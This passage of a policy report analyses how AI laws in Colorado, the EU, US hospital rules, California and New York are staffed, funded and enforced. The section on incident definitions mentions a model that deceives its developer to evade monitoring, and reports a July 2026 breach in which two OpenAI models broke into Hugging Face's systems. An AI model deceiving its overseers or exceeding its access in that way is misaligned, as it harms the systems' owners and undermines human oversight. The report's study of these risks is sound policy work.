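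Colorado's courts have not been sympathetic to such claims. *SMB Advertising, Inc. v. City of Boulder* (Dunn, 2026), decided in April 2026, concerned recordings of a fatal police shooting. Boulder's police had wanted between $1,425 and $8,484 to prepare them for release. The city argued that the state duty to release them was unfunded and therefore optional, but the appeals court disagreed. The trial court had already found that the duty was not unfunded, and that making it optional would in any case contradict the law that imposed it. If courts applied the second finding widely, the statute on unfunded mandates would help local governments only when the legislature had not clearly made a duty mandatory.

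Robert Sheesley, general counsel of the Colorado Municipal League, complained that the state had "blithely disregarded" the statute. His *Ending local subsidies for state programs under TABOR* (2026) suggested relying instead on the Taxpayer Bill of Rights, a 1992 amendment to the state constitution that lets local districts reduce their subsidies to state programmes. Two counties tried this and lost in the state's highest court in 1995. Toomer reported in *Some Colorado laws optional absent state funding, Western Slope counties write* that commissioners in Mesa and Garfield counties had told state leaders they would treat enforcement of certain unfunded laws as optional. The AI law never took effect, so no court had to decide whether it was an unfunded mandate on local governments.

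### From signing to repeal

When Polis signed the law, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. In June 2024 he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, announced that they would revise it. The legislature also changed the membership and remit of an existing task force on AI and biometric technology, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 24-1468 Final Fiscal Note* (2024).

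The next year's regular session ended without an agreement. A bill by Rodriguez and Titone to amend the law failed, and so did a request from Polis and other politicians to delay it until January 2027.

In August 2025, Polis called a special session because a new federal tax and spending law had left the state $1.2 billion short. He ordered a hiring freeze and asked legislators to make the AI law "simpler and less expensive to implement", according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. Rodriguez introduced a full replacement. After the first amendments, JBC Staff (2025), who advise the legislature's budget committee, estimated that the replacement would need $4.8 million and 26.6 posts in the current year. By the end of the session, legislators could agree only to delay the 2024 law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

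Local and federal pressure over the law grew in 2026. In January, the mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora warned in a joint letter that it could impose "millions of dollars in implementation costs", according to Complete Colorado's *Mayors of Colorado's largest cities push against troubled AI law* (2026). Complete Colorado belongs to a free-market think tank that opposed the law, but the letter was the mayors' own. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case against Colorado, according to Enterprise DNA, a technology company's blog. The White House had already said that federal AI money should not go to states with burdensome AI rules.

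On 27 April the court ordered the attorney general not to start enforcing the law, or any law amending it, until the office had finished writing rules and the court had ruled in the xAI case. Meanwhile, a working group that included lawmakers and the offices of the governor and attorney general had looked for a compromise, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Polis signed the resulting act on 14 May. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes it to scrutiny from the federal government and the governor.

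### The act that starts in January 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to consequential decisions from 1 January 2027. It removes the duties that companies found most burdensome but keeps most of the duties to tell people about decisions that affect them.

| | 2024 law (never in effect) | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | AI that makes a decision or is a substantial factor in it | Technology that materially influences a decision |
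| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Required, except for small deployers | Not required |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction and appeal | Explanation of the technology's role within 30 days, correction, and human review where commercially reasonable |
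| Rules by the attorney general | Optional | Required by 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The new act has no exemption for small employers. It mostly exempts hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions or use the technology to decide who gets financial help. Insurers that follow Colorado's rules on algorithms in insurance count as compliant for their insurance business.

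Officials can check the new duties more easily than the old ones. An inspector needs no statistical training to check whether a bank sent an explanation within 30 days. Which tools the law covers is still open to argument, because a tool materially influences a decision if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. This definition is broader than New York City's, but Colorado's attorney general may write rules on what counts as material influence, and New York's experience shows how much rulemaking can narrow a law.

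The act provided $46,190 to the attorney general's department, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. JBC Staff (2026) reported that the estimate was $100,403 and 0.8 posts before the department supplied new information. At 44 working weeks a year, 0.4 posts is about 18 weeks of one lawyer's time. That lawyer has to consult consumer groups, companies and other regulators, hold at least one public hearing and write rules for sectors from lending to education.

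None of this money is for enforcement. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) projects no extra positions from the second year onward and again assumes that companies will obey the law. It also assumes that state agencies can manage their own compliance with existing funds, at least until they know what the rules require.

The rules are due on the day the act takes effect, which could leave companies no time to apply them. If the rules are late, the court order would still prevent enforcement, because it also covers laws that amend the 2024 law. Companies would then have duties that the attorney general, the only official with power to enforce them, could not enforce. From January 2028, the attorney general must report every year how many cases the office has filed and how many companies it has given time to fix violations.

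### Cost, vagueness and competition

Opponents of the 2024 law mainly argued that it was expensive, unclear and bad for business in Colorado. The best evidence that it was unclear comes from the state's own documents, which show that lawyers and technicians in different agencies disagreed about which of their systems the definitions covered. If government departments couldn't settle this with two years' notice, a medium-sized employer would have struggled too. Rules from the attorney general could have solved much of the problem, but the legislature had neither required nor funded them.

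State costs are a weaker explanation for the repeal. Even $5 million was only about 0.4% of the $1.2 billion shortfall. The legislature could also have excluded particular public systems. The failed 2025 amendment would have done so for probation, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025). Agencies' budgets help explain why Polis wanted a delay in August 2025, during a hiring freeze, but not why the 2026 act also freed private lenders and employers from impact assessments, which cost the state almost nothing.

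The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that technology companies would avoid doing business in Colorado, making the state less competitive. This is plausible for a small vendor with few customers there. But the EU's AI Act would have required a company that also sold hiring software in the EU to document and test it anyway, although the EU has since postponed those duties. The Colorado law never took effect, so there is no record of companies leaving because of it.

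Titone replied that companies could make plenty of money from AI without harming people. She thought the real change since 2024 was that the federal government no longer wanted any regulation of AI and hoped to stop Colorado from leading the way. The timing partly supports her, since the court order came less than three weeks before the repeal. But Polis had wanted to change the law since the day he signed it, when Joe Biden was still president.

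The sponsors of the 2026 act argued in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that it still protects consumers, because someone who loses a job or a home due to automated technology would learn what went into the decision and could correct mistakes. This helps people whose files contain errors. It does much less for people whose data are accurate but whom the system treats unfairly, because the act does not require anyone to test the system for discrimination beforehand. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes the act as a repeal of significant portions of the original.

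### Lawsuits in place of public staff

Under both Colorado laws, only the attorney general can sue over a violation, not individuals, and that office also handles every other kind of consumer fraud. The penalty is up to $20,000 per violation, so a landlord that failed to notify 300 rejected tenants could face $6 million if each omission counted separately. But a company usually has 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general sends a notice. A landlord that sent the missing explanations in time would normally pay nothing, so it would lose little by waiting until someone noticed. The attorney general can skip the grace period for repeated violations, or for knowing ones if it can prove that the landlord knew. The grace period expires in 2030.

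Private lawsuits can make up for a shortage of public staff. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have a reason to look for violations, and the state doesn't pay them. Illinois has gone furthest with this approach. Its 2008 law on biometric data lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation when companies collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Facebook settled one case for $650 million, far more than a small state office could usually win.

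Illinois also shows why businesses dislike private lawsuits. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints, because each scan could count as a separate violation. In 2024 the legislature limited employees to one award each. Lawyers choose cases for the money at stake, which may have little to do with the harm. Vague duties make this worse, because a company may settle rather than find out what a jury considers reasonable. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that many people feared private litigation over the ambiguities in Colorado's 2024 law, even though the law did not authorise it. Private lawsuits would therefore have suited the simple notice duties in Colorado's 2026 act better than the 2024 law's duty of care.

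The 2026 act helps private plaintiffs indirectly. It preserves the existing right to sue under discrimination law, and courts must divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault. Neither can any longer use a contract to pass liability for its own discrimination to the other. A rejected applicant also learns from the required explanation that software played a part, and can then ask for its name and developer. As in New York, though, applicants learn nothing from an employer that ignores the notice duty.

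A notice is far from proof. A court can order the employer to hand over its records on other applicants, but only after a lawyer takes the case, and one lost job offer may not be worth enough to cover an expert's fees. Under the 2024 law, many employers would already have had a yearly impact assessment that a court could order them to produce. By dropping that requirement, the legislature made lawsuits harder to win, although it had not given the attorney general the staff to pursue such cases instead.

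## Small deployers: European firms and US hospitals

Colorado's 2024 law would have spared most deployers with fewer than 50 employees from writing impact assessments. The EU's AI Act has no such exemption. From December 2027, a 40-person company that uses software to rank job applicants will have largely the same duties as a bank with 40,000 staff. A federal rule has imposed a comparable duty on American hospitals since May 2025, requiring them to look for discrimination in the tools that guide patient care. Neither the AI Act nor the federal rule came with money for the organisations that have to comply.

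### What the AI Act requires of a deployer

The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of the main duties, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to:

1. follow the provider's instructions for use;
2. assign people to oversee the system who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
3. make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
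4. monitor the system, and if it seems to pose a risk, stop using it and tell the provider and the national authority;
5. keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
6. tell its workers before it uses the system on them, and tell anyone else about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions.

Public bodies must also register their use of the system in an EU database, and may not use a system that its provider has failed to register. Before they first use it, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights. According to Article 27 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the assessment is also required of private organisations that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples. Banks that score borrowers and insurers that price life or health policies must do the assessment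 too. A town hall that ranks job applicants with software must do an assessment that a private employer using the same software can skip.

The assessment describes how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it will affect, what could go wrong for them, who will oversee it, and what happens if something does go wrong.

An inspector could easily check whether a firm sent its notices and kept its logs, but oversight is harder to prove. IAPP warned smaller firms that an organisational chart is not enough, and that they need a named reviewer, rules on when that person must step in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It also found that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often can't show that these cover a particular AI system.

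### A 40-person firm and a small town

Two invented cases show how much work this could be. The firm fills ten jobs a year, and a manager spends three hours per job checking the software's ranking of applicants. The town uses a tool that flags 300 benefit claims a year for investigation, and an official spends 20 minutes on each before acting on it. The hourly cost of €40 and the 2.5 hours for registration come from the Commission's estimate of a provider's registration costs. The other hours are assumptions.

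| Task in the first year | Firm with a hiring tool | Town with a benefits tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study the instructions and write a procedure | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Train two people to oversee the tool | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Write the notices | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Arrange log storage with the vendor | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights | Not required | 60 hours |
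| Register in the EU database | Not required | 2.5 hours |
| Check individual results | 30 hours | 100 hours |
| Review the tool every three months | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Total | 86 hours | 218.5 hours |
| Cost at €40 an hour | €3,440 | €8,740 |

In later years the firm would need about 42 hours and the town 112. Most employers can spare that much time. The firm's difficulty is that the work probably falls on one person who also runs payroll, and that 16 hours of training won't teach two people to recognise a biased ranking.

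Checking flagged claims is the largest item and also the easiest to cut. If the town's official spent three minutes on each claim, the checks would take 15 hours a year instead of 100, and an inspector reading the file would see no difference. Article 26 sets no minimum time and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A busy office will therefore tend to save time on these checks, even though claimants depend on them.

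### Where the official cost estimates come from

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost a user of high-risk AI about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €40 an hour, that is 125 to 200 hours, which is close to the town's workload and far above the firm's. The estimate averages very different uses and predates the final law, which added the fundamental rights assessment.

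Later official figures mostly concern providers. In a staff paper that the Council of the EU circulated with the Omnibus proposal, the Commission put the maximum cost at around €10,000 for a company that supplies a high-risk system and already follows standard business procedures. It acknowledged that there were no reliable calculations of the Act's compliance costs, since most of the rules did not yet apply. The paper gives no separate estimate for a deployer's monitoring or rights assessment.

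To fill the gap, the Commission surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to apply some of the rules early. It received 44 replies over two weeks in September 2025. Almost half came from companies with more than 750 employees, so the survey is a poor guide to a 40-person firm.

A separate panel of small and medium-sized firms received 106 replies. When asked what made the AI Act difficult, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, 18% named access to standards, guidance and other tools, and 12% named a lack of resources. Most of these firms had not yet had to comply with much of the Act, so they may have underestimated the work. But the answers suggest that a clear explanation of who has to do what would help many of them more than a subsidy.

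### How the AI literacy duty became weaker

The AI literacy duty has applied since February 2025 and covers every provider and deployer, including a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. Companies complained that they could not tell what it required.

| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Article 4 (2024) | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff |
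| Commission proposal (November 2025) | The Commission and member states | Encourage companies to provide AI literacy |
| Adopted text (July 2026) | Providers and deployers, with support from the Commission and member states | Take measures to support AI literacy, with no guaranteed level for any individual |

At a Commission meeting in September 2025, companies complained that the word "sufficient" left national authorities wide discretion. In the AI Pact survey, 54% of respondents said the uncertainty had cost them money even though they already trained their staff. More than a third put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and a sixth at up to €50,000.

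The Commission assumed that the average was much lower, because large companies were over-represented in the survey and many firms would train their staff anyway. It chose a figure of up to €1,000 per company without explaining how it was calculated. Multiplied by the 222,750 EU companies with at least ten employees that use AI, this came to €222.75 million a year, more than half of the Omnibus's total projected savings. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the Omnibus estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and that criticism is fair here. The estimate is also out of date, because the adopted text still requires companies to take measures.

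*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, reports that telecoms companies supported the proposal to move the duty to governments. The EU's data protection authorities, the consumer organisation BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors opposed it. The doctors wanted to keep the requirement for sufficient literacy, understandably, since a colleague who misreads a risk score can harm a patient.

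The adopted compromise returned the duty to companies but removed most of what an inspector could have enforced. The European Commission noted in its proposal that training duties for deployers of high-risk systems would remain, so the change matters most for ordinary tools. The European Union justified the change partly by the burden on smaller enterprises, yet it gave the largest companies the same relief. A fixed minimum for small firms, such as a free online course for anyone who uses AI at work, would have cost them little and been easy to check. The Omnibus does require the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, which could still guide companies and inspectors.

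### Relief for small companies that build AI

The Omnibus contains several measures for small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees, and some for slightly larger companies. Most of these measures help providers.

A small provider of a high-risk system may submit its technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. It may also run a simpler quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for companies with fewer than ten employees. Companies with partner or linked enterprises can't use the simpler system, so a start-up that is one-quarter owned by a larger company will usually have to run the full one. The Commission still has to produce both the form and the guidelines on quality management. The simpler rules don't lower the required level of protection, so a small provider must still test its product as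 thoroughly as a large one.

The expected savings are modest. The Commission calculated that the simplified form would save 1,250 companies just above the small-business limit €2,000 each, or €2.5 million a year. It started from 38,000 such companies, of which 41% use AI, a third of those also develop it, and a tenth of those build high-risk systems. Multiplying these figures gives about 520 companies and savings of about €1 million. The Commission seems to have left out the 41% in its published calculation.

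Neither measure helps the 40-person firm that buys a hiring tool, since the firm writes no technical documentation. But the firm could become a provider without noticing if it cancels the hiring software and asks a general chatbot to rank CVs instead. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general AI system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, including testing, documentation and the conformity assessment. The Omnibus requires the chatbot's developer to help with documents and technical access, unless the developer has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Any developer can put that restriction in its terms of use, which would leave the firm with a provider's duties for a model it can't examine.

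Regulatory sandboxes, the Act's supervised test environments, are the other main form of support. Small firms can join for free, and a company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned, and the AI Office may set up another at EU level.

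A sandbox gives a start-up access to officials who will later judge products like its own, which is more useful than a written guide but takes up those officials' time. The Commission planned three posts for the EU-level sandbox. If each project took a quarter of one person's time, the team could supervise 12 at a time. That may help those 12 companies and inform guidance based on their cases, but thousands of small providers can't learn to comply this way. Sandboxes also do little for a town or employer that only wants to use a finished product.

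### The American rule on hospital decision tools

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, so it covers almost every American hospital. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new rules under it in 2024. The *Notice of Final Rule* (2024) lists a section on patient care decision support tools, along with sections on wheelchair access and telehealth. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) gives 1 May 2025 as the date the section on those tools took effect.

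CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, a copy of the federal code, sets out three duties. A hospital must not discriminate through these tools. It must make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

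HHS added the last two parts after health care providers commented that they found it hard to tell whether a tool was discriminatory, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The list of inputs gives hospitals something concrete to look for. In explaining the rule, HHS said it would consider a hospital's size and resources when judging whether its efforts were reasonable. Both choices respond to hospitals' lack of capacity but also limit what patients can expect.

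The search takes a long time because the rule covers much more than AI. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the rule extends to paper triage flowcharts. A hospital that spent two hours on each of 200 formulas, calculators, charts and software tools would need 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time, before it had reduced any risk.

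Looking at inputs can also miss serious bias. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The rule would still cover it because it used age and sex, but a similar tool without those inputs would fall outside the duty to search.

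### Where the rule stands in 2026

The section on decision tools was still in the federal code in February 2026. In June, HHS announced that a court had struck down other parts of the 2024 rules, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026). Those parts extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity.

An October change to how HHS enforces Title VI, the civil rights law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, may matter more. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under which HHS no longer uses disparate impact, meaning a practice's unequal effects regardless of intent, to determine discrimination under that law. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so hospitals could now argue that unequal results alone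 don't break the decision-tool rule either.

The duty to search for risky tools therefore appears to have survived, but HHS has less reason to enforce it on race. Hospitals rarely choose software because it harms Black patients, and almost all algorithmic bias is a matter of effect rather than intent, as Obermeyer's example clearly shows. State discrimination laws and malpractice suits still give hospitals some reason to look for biased tools.

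### How many hospitals test their tools

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, by Paige Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025), analyses responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, for example to identify inpatients whose condition might get worse or to manage appointments. Among the users, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias on such data. More than a third of all the hospitals therefore used predictive models without a local test for bias.

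Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. Most hospitals don't build their own, and 79% of hospitals that used models had them from the company that supplied their electronic patient records. Poor independent hospitals are therefore the most likely to use a vendor's model without testing it locally. Their patients may also differ most from those on whom the vendor developed the model, which would make a local test more valuable there than at a wealthy teaching hospital.

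A newer federal analysis, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, covers the 2024 survey. The share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen to 71%, and of those, 82% reported testing it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The two analyses may not count tests in the same way, so the increase in testing could be smaller than it looks. The gap between hospitals was still wide, with 86% of those in larger systems using predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones.

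Hospitals reported these results themselves, and a "yes" could mean a careful study or a quick spreadsheet check. Both surveys took place before the decision-tool duties began in May 2025, so they can't show whether the rule made hospitals test more.

### What vendors can test and what they can't

Having one vendor test a model would cost less than having 2,000 hospitals repeat the work. The vendor has the training data, the engineers and results from many customers, while a small hospital may have no data scientist. The AI Act largely follows this logic, since providers do the testing and deployers follow their instructions.

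Small patient numbers are another reason to move the duty to vendors. Suppose a rural hospital has 1,000 admissions a year, 60 patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and six of the 60 are Black. If a tool detects sepsis in 40 of the other 54 patients and four of the six Black patients, its detection rates are 74% and 67%. One more detection among the Black patients would raise their rate to 83%. The hospital can't tell from these figures whether the tool is biased, however much it spends on analysis.

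A vendor's tests may not predict how well its tool works in a particular hospital. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues checked a sepsis model from Epic, a leading supplier of patient record software, on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model performed much worse than Epic had reported, missing 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Epic later revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, which moved some of the work back to hospitals.

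A vendor can't know before installation that a hospital will enter laboratory results two hours late, that it will set the alert threshold too low, or that its nurses will begin to ignore the alerts. Nor can the vendor of the hiring tool know whether the firm's recruiters will read past the tenth name on the list. A law that made the vendor solely responsible would also encourage it to protect itself with restrictive instructions that a small customer couldn't follow.

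A sensible division of work would have vendors test for accuracy and bias across all their customers and publish the results, while deployers check their own data, settings and habits. American policy had moved in that direction with a 2024 federal rule requiring developers of certified patient record software to give customers standard information about the predictive tools they supplied, including how they had tested them. In December 2025 the government proposed removing this "model card" requirement.

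Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the rule, released in October 2026, removed 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven more to save $1.5 billion. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, argues that the looser rules lower developers' costs but force health systems to develop their own ways of vetting AI. Yesil's company works on health AI and could benefit from that demand, but the argument is sound. A hospital can refuse to buy a tool that comes without test results, but a small one has little power to make its main software supplier produce them.

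Health organisations have asked HHS for help with governing AI and evaluating tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). Shared testing would be one way to provide it. If 30 hospitals like the rural one pooled a year of data, they would have 1,800 sepsis cases, 180 of them in Black patients. That would be enough to estimate how often the tool caught sepsis in Black patients to within about six percentage points. A single team could do the analysis for all 30, and each hospital would only have to check whether its own staff respond to the alerts.

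## Rules for frontier developers in California, New York and Washington

Unlike a rural hospital or a 40-person firm, companies that train the most capable AI models can afford to test them, but the government lacks the staff and expertise to oversee these companies. California and New York have passed laws that require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, while the federal government relies mostly on voluntary commitments.

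An official can visit a company's website to check that it has published a plan, but neither state gives anyone the job of judging whether the plan is good enough. That job requires people who understand, for example, how a model might help someone make a weapon, and who can test the model themselves.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Federal government (White House accord) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
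| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Signed in September 2026; first deadlines on 31 December |
| Binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who pays for oversight | State taxpayers | The large developers | Each company, for its own auditor |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Federal reporting system, still planned |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
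| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company | The company | The company |

### What SB 53 requires

California first attempted a more ambitious law, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required outside audits and set up a state Board of Frontier Models. An earlier draft, summarised in the legislative database LegiPlex, would have let a state division charge developers fees for reviewing their yearly certifications. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that rules needed an empirical basis, and convened a group of experts. SB 53 follows some of their recommendations. It became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

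The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Senate's final analysis of the bill, sets out the duties. They apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the full set:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and then follow it;
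- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager.

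According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no specific standards for these documents. A company can set a lax threshold for unacceptable risk, as it can under the EU's code of practice. But if it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Lawmakers removed several stronger provisions before passing the law. A July 2025 version, as described by the California State Assembly, would have required yearly outside audits of whether a company followed its own protocol, starting in 2030 to give an audit industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. According to the California Legislature, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

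The remaining duties cost companies little. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, called them minimal compared with what the companies were already doing voluntarily, and Anthropic supported the bill.

### Ten posts in California

California passed SB 53 without an appropriation, although the attorney general's Department of Justice had warned that it could not absorb the cost. The Governor then asked for money for the budget year that began in July 2026, six months after the law took effect. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the amounts.

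| Office | Work under SB 53 | Posts requested | Money requested for 2026–27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Emergency Services | Collects and reviews incident reports and risk summaries | 2 | $618,000 |
| Department of Justice | Enforces the law | 8 | $2.2 million |

The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved both requests unchanged. Ten posts is far more than the 0.4 of a post that Colorado gave its attorney general, and California has only a few companies to monitor.

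The posts may be in the wrong department, however. Earlier versions of the bill sent incident reports to the attorney general, and the Justice Department based its estimate of eight posts partly on reviewing them. Late amendments moved that work to the Office of Emergency Services, so legislators voted without an estimate of what it would cost there. The office mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and the 911 system. It was to get three posts and $668,000 in the same budget to help cities plan pet evacuations, slightly more than for frontier AI.

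Two people can still do what the law requires. If ten companies each sent four risk summaries a year, two officials working 44 weeks could spend more than two weeks of one official's time on each summary. They would also have to review incident reports, as required by the text CounselStack reproduces, and write an annual report. That leaves enough time to read everything and notice a missing section, but the time would not help them judge whether a company's test for biological risk was well designed. The Justice Department's planned lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries would struggle with that too, unless the department's outside consultants had the right background.

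Under SB 53, California must plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, only if the legislature appropriates funds for it. The responsible agency estimated that the planning stage would cost $2.5 million. Making a duty conditional on funding is more honest than ordering an agency to find the money somewhere. But CalCompute is also the part of SB 53 that could have done most for outside scrutiny, since academics need computing power to check a company's safety claims.

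### What counts as an incident

Developers and members of the public report incidents through a portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre. The portal's page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not give the number of reports received. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce anonymised, aggregated summaries of the incidents.

The number may well be small, because late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. New York modelled its own law on California's, and its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, shows how narrow the definition is. It covers:

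- access to or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, if someone dies or is injured as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

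The July 2026 breach, in which two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, would be hard to fit into this list. Such a break-in usually injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the models had deceived the company, and its lawyers could reasonably have argued that they had not. The EU's voluntary code, by contrast, calls for a report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

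A state office that receives no reports can't conclude that nothing has gone wrong. Widening the definition would cost the state very little, and the state would probably learn more from that than from doubling the office's staff.

### New York's charge on developers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its publication duties resemble California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if lives are at risk.

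The larger difference is that New York's act makes AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue pay for their supervision. It gives the work to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already charges the banks and insurers it supervises.

1. Each developer files a statement naming its owners and contact people, and renews it at least every two years.
2. The department adds up what it costs to administer the act, including indirect costs, and divides the total among the developers.
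3. A developer that has not filed its statement and paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for these companies, so the ban on operating is the real threat.

The act sets no fee and requires "pro rata" shares without specifying what they should be proportional to. If the office cost as much as California's ten posts, about $2.8 million a year, and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay around $280,000, less than 0.06% of revenue for even the smallest company covered. If the shares were proportional to revenue, a developer with 40% of the group's total would pay about $1.1 million. Even an office five times as large would cost these companies little relative to their revenue.

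New York's approach is therefore a good answer to the unfunded mandate, because the companies that create the work pay for it and the office doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for its budget. But the act sets no minimum staffing, so the department could still run the office with a few people. A regulator funded by fees may also grow too close to the companies that pay them, which has long been a worry in drug review.

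The charge funds only the office's powers under the act, which let it collect documents, review incident reports and publish a list of the developers that have filed. The office cannot reject a weak framework or require a developer to hand over a model for testing. Only the attorney general can sue over a missing or misleading document, and the charge probably doesn't cover the cost of those lawsuits.

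Still, the office can write rules, and it may add reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could require developers to explain how they ran a test and what the model did when it failed. Specialists who know which questions to ask could then judge the quality of a company's work without access to the model, and the charge allows the department to hire them. This is the strongest reason to expect more from New York than from California.

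### Federal testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the obvious place in the federal government for such specialists. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and tests models by agreement with the companies. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, a small fraction of what the British institute started with.

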